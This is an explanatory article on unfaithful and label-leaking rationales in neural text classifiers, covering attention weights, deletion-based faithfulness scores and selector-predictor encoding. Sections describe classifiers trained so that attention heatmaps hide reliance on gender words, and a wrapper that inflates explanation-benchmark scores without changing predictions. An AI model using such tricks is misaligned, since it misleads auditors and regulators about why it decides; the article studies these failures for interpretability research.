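# Unfaithful and label-leaking rationales in text classifiers

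## What makes a rationale unfaithful or label-leaking?

A text classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and people can't directly see from their millions or billions of learned numbers why a text got its label. Researchers therefore build classifiers that also output a *rationale*, which is presented as the reason for the prediction. An *extracted rationale* is a subset of the input's words, while a *free-text rationale* is an explanation written in the model's own words.

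Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, invented a review that shows what can go wrong: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose a classifier wrongly calls it negative, when the reviewer wanted more of the film. People need reasons for wrong predictions at least as much as for right ones. An extracted rationale might be the single word "disappointed", and a free-text rationale might read "The reviewer was disappointed by the film's length."

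Suppose that in the training data "Iran" was an even more reliable sign of a negative review than "disappointed", and that the classifier learned this. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" then flips the prediction to positive. In that case both rationales are plausible as remarks on the review but unfaithful, because they are wrong about the classifier.

A different failure is *label leakage*, where the rationale gives away the predicted label, so that an observer can name the label from the rationale alone. For example, the free-text rationale "This is a negative review" reveals the label without identifying what in the review produced it.

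### Where rationales come from

The easiest rationales to obtain come from *attention weights*, which many classifiers already compute. These classifiers average over the positions of the input, and the attention weights, which sum to one, set how much each position contributes. If "disappointed" has a weight of 0.6 and no other word has more than 0.1, "disappointed" can be given as the rationale. But as DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out in *ERASER*, the network has usually mixed information between positions before it takes the average. A high weight at the position of "disappointed" may therefore partly be a weight on information from "Iran", and researchers still dispute what such weights show.

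Other methods score each word after the classifier has been trained. The simplest deletes a word and measures how much the output changes. If the probability of "negative" is 0.8 for the whole review and 0.3 without "Iran", then "Iran" scores 0.5. This requires running the classifier again for every word, and it can understate importance when either of two words would be enough alone, because deleting just one changes little. Gradient methods are faster. They measure how quickly the output changes when the numbers that represent a word change slightly. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), runs the classifier on many altered copies of one input and fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to the results. The simple model's coefficients are the scores, and they describe the classifier only for inputs close to the original. *Have We Learned to Explain?*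 (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) cites a warning that gradient methods gave explanations that looked acceptable even for networks with random parameters.

A third approach builds the rationale into the classifier. In a *selector-predictor model* one part selects words and a second part predicts from those words alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the design and trained both parts together, without showing them any human-marked rationales, to minimise

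cost = squared prediction error + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected).

The second term keeps the rationale short, and the third favours whole phrases over scattered words. When predicting the appearance rating in beer reviews, the model selected about 14% of the words, and 96% of its selections fell in sentences that people had marked as about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention-based model. These figures measure agreement with human annotations and do not establish what drove the prediction.

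Jacovi and Goldberg note that the literature accepts rationales from this design as faithful because the predictor cannot use words it never receives. But the selector reads the whole review. Their Iran example is about a selector-predictor model whose selector has learned to imitate human-marked rationales. The selector reads "Iran", in effect classifies the review as negative, and passes on "disappointed", the sort of word people mark. Because the selector's choice of word depends on the label, "disappointed" is as good a signal to the predictor as "Iran" would have been. The rationale accurately records what the predictor saw but misrepresents the model as a whole, because it leaves out the selector's use of "Iran".

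Finally, a model can write its explanation, either before, with or after the label. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, tried two orders. In one, a first network wrote an explanation and a second network predicted the label from the explanation alone. In the other, a network predicted the label and then wrote an explanation conditioned on it. Explaining first was less accurate (81.6% against 84.0%), but the researchers graded more of its explanations as correct in a small sample (about 50% against 35%). Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, trained a model to output the label and explanation as one string. Given a review that complains about the acting, it learns to output "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". The label still comes first, so the explanation can depend on it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*,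 also built a version in which one shared model produces the label and the explanation separately, so that the explanation depends only on the input.

None of these orders guarantees faithfulness. Narang and colleagues warned that their model might make up a reasonable-sounding explanation, and *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) quotes that warning as a reason for testing such models further. Even a model that explains first has the selector's loophole. To write a reason for a label, it must already have chosen the label, at least implicitly, and whatever determined that choice need not appear in the text.

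### Two datasets of human explanations

Models that write explanations usually learn from explanations written by people, and much of the research on these models uses two collections. Camburu and colleagues built e-SNLI on top of SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair is labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral, depending on whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers saw the pair and its correct label, highlighted the words they thought essential, and then wrote an explanation. In one pair, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The label is contradiction, and the worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

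Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected CoS-E in much the same way for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, as described in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. It is far smaller, with 8,560 questions in its first version and 10,962 in its second. In one example, the question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

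The explanations vary in quality. Camburu and colleagues found an error rate of just under 10% in a sample of 1,000 e-SNLI explanations. CoS-E is worse, and Narang and colleagues found entries that make no sense. For example, one question asks what you fill with ink to print. The answer is "printer", but the explanation is "health complications". Even in good entries, the workers explained why the correct label is correct and knew nothing about any model. A model that learns to imitate them therefore learns to write what a person would write, which may not reflect the causes of its own predictions.

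### Faithful, plausible, simulatable

The most often cited definitions come from an opinion piece, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). It defines an explanation as *faithful* to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and *plausible* to the degree that it convinces people. Researchers often measure plausibility by how closely an explanation matches the reasons people would give. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful rationale may be the worst case here, because it removes the judge's motive to check.

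A rationale can also be implausible but faithful. Camburu and colleagues describe a classifier from Ribeiro and colleagues that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, largely by using words in the message headers such as "Posting" and "Host". A rationale consisting of the word "Posting" would seem absurd to most people, but it would be faithful, and useful because it would show that the classifier relies on the headers.

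*Simulatability* is how well an observer, called the simulator, can predict a model's output. The simulator may be a person or another trained model. To credit a rationale with an effect, one compares the simulator's accuracy with and without it:

gain = accuracy given input and rationale − accuracy given input alone.

This gain does not measure faithfulness, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. The highlighted words play no part in the classifier's predictions, but users who notice the pattern, or trust the nicer-looking highlights more, will make better decisions with the system. In a two-label task, they could also predict the classifier's output by judging the review themselves and reversing their verdict if the highlights are punctuation.

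Faithfulness does not guarantee simulatability either. If only "Iran" is marked in the Iran review, the mark is accurate, but a person who does not know about the odd correlation has no reason to guess "negative". A plausible explanation can also fail this test. If the classifier outputs "negative" and its explanation is that the reviewer found the history interesting, the explanation resembles what a person would write for the correct label and leads the simulator to guess the wrong output. Hase and colleagues raise this case against scoring explanations by their word overlap with human ones.

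How could anyone establish faithfulness, then? Jacovi and Goldberg rule out asking people whether an explanation looks faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They find that existing tests rest on some mix of three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
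- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

None of these is strictly true, and the third fails even for a common phrase like "not disappointed". They are also more useful for refuting a method than for confirming one, because a single counterexample is enough to refute it, while confirming it would require checking an enormous number of inputs.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be measured in degrees. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information and must differ from that process on some inputs. Under a yes-or-no standard, every method will eventually fail, and each new paper that proves one unfaithful adds little. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or in a given region of inputs. The argument seems right for large networks. It has less force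 for a classifier simple enough to be its own explanation, such as the single rule that a review containing "terrible" is negative, though that rule would misclassify a positive review containing "anything but terrible". The bigger problem is practical, because Jacovi and Goldberg call for graded measures but leave others to construct them. Without a scale, it is hard to tell whether a method is faithful enough or just hasn't been proved unfaithful yet.

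### Two forms of label leakage

The cruder form of leakage is restating the answer. Rajani and colleagues had to delete explanations like "[answer] is the only option that is correct" and collect new ones. In e-SNLI, workers reused templates, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" for neutral pairs. Anyone who knows this habit can infer the label from the template, even though it never mentions the label. Camburu and colleagues replaced 11% of their explanations for reasons like these.

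An extracted rationale can leak the label even if it contains no informative words. In the standard illustration, which dates back at least to *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), a selector marks a full stop when the review is positive and a comma when it is negative. On the Iran review, the selector reads the full text, classifies it as negative and marks the comma after "Iran". The predictor receives only that comma and outputs "negative", because a lone comma accompanied that label throughout training. The prediction error is low and the rationale is one character long, so the training loss used by Lei and colleagues is close to its minimum. That loss doesn't penalise the trick, and Jethani and colleagues proved that this kind of training can favour it. Leakage through the choice of words, regardless of their meaning, is called *encoding*.

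Selections from real models are harder to interpret. For a review that compares a beer to swamp water, the model of Lei and colleagues selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no". A variant whose selector received the predicted label selected ". looks", "no" and "no". *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* presents both as degenerate. Both are poor rationales, but such fragments do not prove that the selector is using a code to pass on the label, since "no head, no lacing" is a genuine complaint about a beer.

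A rationale can also encode the label through words that look like plausible evidence. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, imagine a review in which the day was "terrible" and the film "not great". The selector identifies the review as negative from "not great" but marks "terrible", which is usually a stronger sign of a bad review but here describes the day. Their formal definition covers both this case and the comma. Write x_v for the words at the selected positions v, and E_v for the fact that the selector chose exactly those positions. The rationale encodes if E_v still carries information about the label once x_v is known. The comma meets this definition because its presence in a review is almost no evidence of the label, while the selector's choice of it reveals the label.

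Human highlights can also carry such a signal. The e-SNLI rules required workers to highlight at least one premise word in entailment and contradiction pairs and forbade them from highlighting any in neutral pairs. Anyone can therefore tell neutral pairs from the rest by checking whether the premise has a highlight, without reading the text.

An explanation can leak its label and still be good, because a good reason tends to point to its conclusion. "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed" reveals the label "contradiction" and also supplies the actual ground for it. When Camburu and colleagues trained a network to guess the label from the explanation alone, it was right 96.83% of the time, partly because they had asked workers for explanations that make sense without the sentence pair. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak the label about 97% of the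 time in e-SNLI and about 85% in CoS-E, so a rule against leakage would exclude most of what people regard as explanation. Only 58% of the explanations in the first version of CoS-E state the correct answer explicitly, which suggests that many of the others imply it, as "a good time" implies "have fun".

Leakage spoils the measurement because a simulator that does better with the rationale than without it may be using the reason given or merely the revealed answer. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) notes that many methods make the simulator's task trivial by revealing the answer. LIME's output, for example, includes a predicted probability. To avoid the problem, the paper tests people on different inputs from the ones they saw explained. Hase and colleagues instead keep the same inputs and score leaking and non-leaking explanations separately.

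## Do attention weights show why a classifier made its prediction?

Most of the dispute over attention weights concerns classifiers that contain a recurrent network. Such a network goes through a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, at each word. A bidirectional network makes one pass from each end, so its hidden state at any word can hold information from the whole text. The classifier then scores the hidden states, converts the scores into attention weights α₁ to α_T, and predicts the label from the weighted average

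α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_T h_T,

where h_t is the hidden state at word t. A heatmap of attention colours the words, but the weights multiply the hidden states, which is why a highlight on "disappointed" in the Iran review may partly reflect "Iran".

### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both conditions on seven binary classification tasks, including film reviews (IMDB), newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) and hospital notes that may indicate diabetes. They also used question answering tasks and the SNLI sentence pairs.

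To check agreement, they ranked each text's words by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out score (how much the output changes without the word). They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (word pairs in the same order − word pairs in opposite order) / all word pairs.

A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. On IMDB, attention and gradients had a τ of about 0.44, so they agreed on the order of roughly 72% of word pairs. On 20 Newsgroups, τ was 0.07 for one label and 0.21 for the other. Attention's τ with leave-one-out scores was similar or lower. But when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that handles each word separately, τ with gradients rose to between 0.67 and 0.79 on these two datasets. That suggests much of the disagreement arises because the recurrent network mixes information across words. Attention ranks the resulting hidden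 states, while gradients and leave-one-out scores rank the words themselves.

Low agreement doesn't show which ranking is wrong. Jain and Wallace say that gradients are not ground truth and that how high τ should be is subjective. Still, with the recurrent network, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed more with each other than either did with attention.

Their other two experiments changed the weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. One example is a review that calls a film a "waste of time". The classifier gives it a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heatmap highlights "waste". Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the positions at random, 100 times for each text, and measured the effect by *total variation distance*:

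TVD = ½ × sum over labels of |old probability − new probability|.

With two labels, this is the change in the probability of either one. For the "waste of time" review, the median change was 0.006. The change was also small for many other texts, even when one word had a very large weight. But shuffling changed the predictions a lot for notes that the classifier labeled as diabetic, perhaps because a few words in those notes are near-conclusive evidence.

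Random shuffling might miss the most damaging alternatives, so they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by at most 0.01. They measured the difference by *Jensen-Shannon divergence*:

JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α‖m) + ½ KL(β‖m),

where m is the average of the two sets of weights α and β, and KL(α‖m) is the sum of α_t × ln(α_t / m_t) over all positions. The JSD is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets have no position in common. If two words have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, swapping them gives a JSD of 0.37. For the "waste of time" review, the search found weights that highlight "was" instead of "waste" and leave the probability at 0.01. For many texts in most of the datasets, it found weights close to the maximum distance.

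Jain and Wallace concluded that it is misleading to present "waste" as responsible for a prediction when attention weights that highlight "was" would have produced the same prediction. Finding such weights is somewhat easier than it sounds. If the original prediction is 0.01, any prediction from 0 to 0.02 is within the tolerance, so weights that make the classifier even more certain always pass.

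### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but raised two objections to the altered weights. First, attention weights depend on the rest of the model. A trained component computes them from the hidden states, but Jain and Wallace bypassed it and chose new weights for each text separately, without producing a single model that would generate those weights. Second, attention could provide *an* explanation without providing the only one. An average IMDB review has 179 words, and many different weightings of 179 hidden states produce the same probability.

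The objection about uniqueness is strongest if an explanation only has to be plausible, since several explanations can be plausible at once. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that very different weights with the same output are a problem for someone who wants to know what the prediction depended on. They therefore ran four tests using an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network.

They first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all by retraining them with every attention weight fixed at the same value. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped 20 Newsgroups and another news task as unsuitable for the debate. The result weakens Jain and Wallace's most striking correlation, 0.07, because it comes from a task on which attention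 barely matters, but it doesn't affect their correlation of 0.44 on IMDB.

Next they retrained the normal classifier with eight random seeds to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights stayed similar on SST, a set of short film-review sentences. They varied widely on the diabetes notes with a negative label, so it is less surprising that a deliberate search found very different weights there. This variation also makes the heatmaps harder to interpret, although classifiers trained with different seeds may really rely on different words.

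In the third test, they imposed the LSTM's weights on a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help this model. The table gives the simpler model's F1 with weights from four sources, the last of which is an adversarial LSTM from the fourth test.

| Dataset | Equal weights | Its own learned weights | The LSTM's weights | The adversary's weights |
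|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simpler model did better on all four datasets with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that the LSTM's weights aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. A weight can mark a word that is useful for predicting the label without showing that the LSTM's prediction depended on it. And because the LSTM has processed the whole text, the pattern of its weights could pass the label to the simpler model, a loophole similar to the one in selector-predictor models.

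The fourth test answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's own objection about independence. They trained an adversarial LSTM on the whole dataset to minimise

loss = TVD from the original's predictions − λ × KL(adversary's weights ‖ original's weights).

A larger λ rewards the adversary more for attention weights that differ from the original model's. On IMDB, one adversary reached an average JSD of 0.405 with an F1 of 0.906. With a larger λ, the JSD rose to 0.615, close to the maximum, and F1 was 0.905. On the diabetes notes, F1 did not fall at a JSD of 0.409, but it had dropped to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646. For a given change in the predictions, the adversaries generally could not move their weights as far as the text-by-text search had, so Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated. But Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that adversarial weights exist for some tasks and should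 worry anyone looking for the one faithful explanation of a prediction.

They find it somewhat reassuring that the adversary's weights work poorly as a guide for the simpler model. On IMDB, the simpler model's score falls to 0.700 with these weights, while the adversary itself scores 0.905. The most likely reason is that the adversary moves information between hidden states before averaging them, so a weight on an uninformative word can pick up evidence from elsewhere. If so, the adversary's heatmap would mislead people about which words it uses, even though the adversary computed those weights itself.

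Jain and Wallace's title, "Attention is not Explanation", overstates the finding, since they didn't show that the weights of a normally trained classifier are meaningless. Their results still support the narrower claim that, with a recurrent encoder, a high weight on a word is not enough to conclude that the prediction depended on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights carry information about which words are useful and that claims about attention need baselines, but they did not show that a heatmap of those weights is a faithful rationale.

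Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar middle position with a less demanding test. They asked only whether attention correctly ranks the hidden states, regardless of which words those states represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted label changed. In recurrent classifiers with attention over sentences, 84% to 90% of texts kept their label both when the top-weighted sentence was removed in this way and when a random sentence was removed instead. This may be partly because a text can contain several sentences that are each sufficient for the prediction.

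Serrano and Smith compared attention rankings with gradient rankings by removing hidden states from the top of each ranking downward until the label changed. In every model with an encoder that mixes information across words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Without such an encoder, attention generally did as well as gradients or better. They call attention a noisy predictor of importance, which seems fair.

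### Training attention to mislead

A developer can also exploit the gap between words and hidden states. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which gender was a strong clue. They added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = −λ × ln(1 − total attention on gender words).

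The penalty cut the share of attention that a recurrent classifier put on gender words from 50.3% to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A classifier given text without the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised one was almost certainly still using them.

Three graduate students then looked at highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of the predictions with normal attention and for none with the manipulated attention. They also rated the manipulated highlights nearly as trustworthy as the normal ones (2.67 against 3.00 out of 4). The study was small, but the manipulated heatmaps still looked plausible, with highlights on sensible words like "medicine".

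Pruthi and colleagues found two ways that words with little attention could still affect the prediction. In a task where pronouns determine the label, they set the attention on pronouns to zero after training. A recurrent classifier was still right more than 99% of the time, because neighbouring hidden states held information about the pronouns. The accuracy of a classifier that doesn't mix information between words fell to about 50%. Training had instead made that classifier's pronoun vectors much longer, so that even a tiny weight on them had a large effect. These results don't imply that ordinary training hides anything, but a regulator who receives only a heatmap can't tell which kind of training produced it.

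### Attention in transformers

Heatmaps are harder to interpret for transformers, the design behind current language models. Transformers have many layers, and each layer mixes information between positions again. Within a layer, several units called heads compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel. The base version of BERT, a transformer that researchers often use for classification, has 144 heads, so whoever makes a heatmap must choose which weights to show.

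The length of the vectors matters here too, as does their direction. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define the contribution of a token (a word or part of one) to a layer's output as

contribution = attention weight × (length of the token's vector / length of the output) × cosine of the angle between them.

A token with an attention weight of 0.6 whose vector is a tenth as long as the output can contribute at most 0.06 of the output's length. In four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, researchers removed the tokens that each of four measures ranked highest or lowest and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Raw attention was the worst measure, and their full formula was the best.

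Their main comparison left out *attention sinks*, tokens that attract a lot of attention despite having little content. Including them would have made attention look even worse. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured sinks in models that process images and text. In most of the model families that had sinks, these tokens took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output vector's length. In some layers of Gemma-4, however, sinks had vectors of ordinary size and did affect the output, so the same attention heatmap can mean different things in different models.

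Changing attention directly has given similar results. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised small language models' attention to punctuation and words like "the" and "of" by 16% to 24%. This did not affect retrieval from context in two of the models and had little net benefit or did some harm in the others, though they ran each LLaMA model with only two random seeds.

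*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) provides the best recent evidence in favour of attention. For one model, Phi-3.5-mini, the average weight over all heads was a poor predictor of the effect of deleting text. The researchers then learned a coefficient for each head from 2,000 training examples, using 32 random deletions per example. With these coefficients, attention predicted the effects of deletions in new texts about as well as methods that run many deletions on every text. So attention weights do contain information about these effects, but the researchers needed deletions to learn which heads were informative.

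*Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) also uses attention, combining it with gradients and internal activations. The method beat raw attention in deletion tests on BERT classifiers, but those tests favored it, because it discards candidate rationales that do badly in a deletion test before producing its final one.

Some developers still offer attention weights as explanations. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, built a classifier that predicts which laws apply to a legal case and presents the most heavily weighted sentences as its reasons. It encodes each sentence separately before attention combines them, so each weight applies to one sentence alone. The researchers also tested whether removing the top sentences changed the prediction.

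## Can deleting words reveal an unfaithful extracted rationale?

If a classifier relied on the words in its rationale, deleting them should change its prediction. The ERASER benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues turned this idea into standard scores. It includes seven datasets in which people marked the text that supports each label. Average input length ranges from 16 tokens for the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, through 774 for film reviews, to 4,761 for full articles about clinical trials. The other four datasets cover everyday knowledge (CoS-E), fact-checking (FEVER), reading comprehension (MultiRC) and yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages (BoolQ).

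ERASER measures agreement with people separately from faithfulness. A model's span of words counts as a match if the words it shares with a human span make up more than half of all the words that either span covers. If people marked "disappointed that it's so short" and the model marked "disappointed that it's", they share three words out of five, so the model gets credit. This measures plausibility, so a classifier that really relied on "Iran" would get the same credit for marking those words.

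### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two faithfulness scores use the probability p that the classifier gives to its predicted label:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

Suppose p is 0.90 for the full text, 0.30 without the rationale and 0.85 for the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, so this rationale does well on both.

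The scores can also disagree. If a review calls a film both "terrible" and "a waste of time", the word "terrible" may be sufficient, but deleting it changes little because the other phrase remains. Length matters too, since a rationale that includes the whole text has a sufficiency of 0 without singling anything out. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. On e-SNLI, they got these scores for one BERT-based classifier:

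| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random choice | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Attention barely beat random choice on comprehensiveness and was worse than random on sufficiency. It did better on film reviews, where its sufficiency was 0.097 against 0.330 for random choice (lower is better). It also agreed with people more than any other method did on those reviews, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). LIME's lead is less impressive because LIME scores words by removing them and recording how the output changes, which is close to what the test measures.

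A rationale can also get a better sufficiency score by omitting evidence against the prediction. LIME and many similar methods score words by their effect on one chosen label, so words that count against that label rank last. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, give the example of a hospital note saying that a patient "denies chest pain". The patient's chance of readmission might be 55% given the full note but appear to be 80% without the word "denies". If a classifier gave these probabilities, sufficiency would be 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25, which is better than the score of 0 for a rationale that kept the probability at 55%. Jethani and colleagues proposed scoring words by how well they preserve the probabilities of all labels, but on hospital discharge summaries their alternatives did no better than LIME.

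### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting "disappointed" and "short" from the Iran review leaves "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only that it's so." People don't write reviews like that, so the classifier wasn't trained on such text. The main objection to deletion tests is that the predicted label's probability may fall because the text has become strange, even if the deleted words were unimportant.

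Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a different basis. For a given trained classifier, they argue, removing the words is clearly what changed the prediction. The problem is that the size of the change depends on things people don't expect an explanation to reflect.

One thought experiment uses a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To "delete" a word, a researcher replaces it with a blank token that never appeared in training. The word's importance is then p(word) − p(blank), and p(blank) depends largely on the classifier's starting weights and random seed. If the classifier gives "terrible" a 0.95 probability of being negative, the word's importance is 0.45 when p(blank) is 0.5 but only 0.05 when p(blank) is 0.9, even though the classifier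 may have learned the same thing about the word in both cases. This objection is stronger than the usual one because it explains how a correct measurement of a classifier can still mislead people about what it learned.

The result also depends on how the words are deleted. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways, including cutting them out, replacing them with the blank token and setting their vectors to zero. For BERT on short film reviews, accuracy was up to 10 points lower with zeros than with the blank token.

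To make such inputs familiar to the classifier, Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training text, with the same label, that kept only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but it made classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. The deletion scores often got worse, however. One method tries many random rationales and keeps the one with the best score. On BoolQ, its comprehensiveness fell from 0.56 with ordinary training to 0.32 with the new training. Hase and colleagues explain that deletions that push the probability to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the inputs are unfamiliar. So some of the original 0.56 probably came from the classifier's odd behavior on texts with missing words.

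They concede that the random seed may still affect the scores after this training. The remedy also requires a new classifier, so it can't help someone auditing one already in use.

### Raising the scores without changing the predictions

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far this weakness can distort the scores. They put a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. A second network in the wrapper recognises whether an input is a complete text, a rationale alone or a text with its rationale missing. The wrapper then does one of three things:

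- It passes a complete text to the original classifier and returns the usual prediction.
- It gives a rationale alone a probability of 1 for the label that the rationale supports.
- It gives a text without its rationale a probability of 0 for that label.

On the Movies dataset, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention rationales from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or rationales. For random rationales, comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 without the wrapper. Both versions of the classifier treat complete reviews the same way, so the higher scores can't mean the rationales explain those predictions any better.

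Sufficiency hardly changed for attention on Movies. Hsia and colleagues report a rise from −0.11 to −0.09, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. There was less room for improvement because the original classifier was already confident when it saw only the rationale.

The results of Hase and colleagues show that unfamiliar inputs affect the scores even when nobody is using such a wrapper to cheat, so comparing several methods on one ordinary classifier is only partly fair. A developer who wants to pass an audit also has a reason to use the wrapper.

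Researchers still use these scores. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines sufficiency in another way, as 1 minus any fall in probability. The earlier example has a sufficiency of 0.05 in ERASER, −0.05 in Hsia and colleagues and 0.95 in this paper. Metzner, Gao and colleagues tried using the score to choose which human highlights from cancer pathology reports to add to a classifier's training data, but found it unreliable for this.

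### Encoding in selector-predictor models

DeYoung and colleagues did not apply the deletion scores to selector-predictor models. They considered these models faithful by construction because the predictor sees only the selected words, though they noted in a footnote that this assumes the parts are independent. But one of their baselines, the model of Lei and colleagues, trains the selector and predictor together. Measuring sufficiency would not have exposed a problem anyway. The predictor gives the same output when it receives the rationale again, so the score is always 0.

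Joint training breaks the assumption because the two parts can develop a code. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani et al., 2021) proves this for a simple setting in which the input determines the label with certainty, there are at least as many input positions as labels, and every extra selected position adds to the training loss. In that setting, the best solution to the training problem never selects more than one position.

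The selector described earlier, which marks a full stop or a comma to signal the label, could use word position instead. It could select the first word of a positive review and the second word of a negative one. A rationale with five words of real evidence can't produce better predictions than this one-word code, and it incurs a larger length penalty, so training pushes the selector towards the code.

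The argument also applies to uncertain labels, because a 20-word review has about a million possible selections of words, enough for the selector to encode a fairly precise probability. The predictor doesn't need the words' positions. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that picks one word for a positive review and two for a negative one, so the number of words is enough to identify the label.

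These arguments concern what training rewards, and real training may not find the best solution. But L2X, a selector-predictor system, came close when Jethani and colleagues trained it to recognise handwritten digits. It classified 96.0% of the images correctly from one selected pixel out of 784, compared with 97.8% for a classifier that saw every pixel. One pixel's brightness is very weak evidence of which digit an image shows, so the selector must have been encoding its own answer in the pixel's location.

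The selector can also leave out a feature that it used to decide what else to show. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. A heart scan may best predict a patient's risk of death if troponin is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be better if it is normal. The selector can use the troponin result to choose the relevant image and then pass on only that image, so the rationale omits a test that mattered for every patient. In three artificial datasets where one feature similarly determined which others were relevant, L2X selected that feature in only 24% to 62% of cases.

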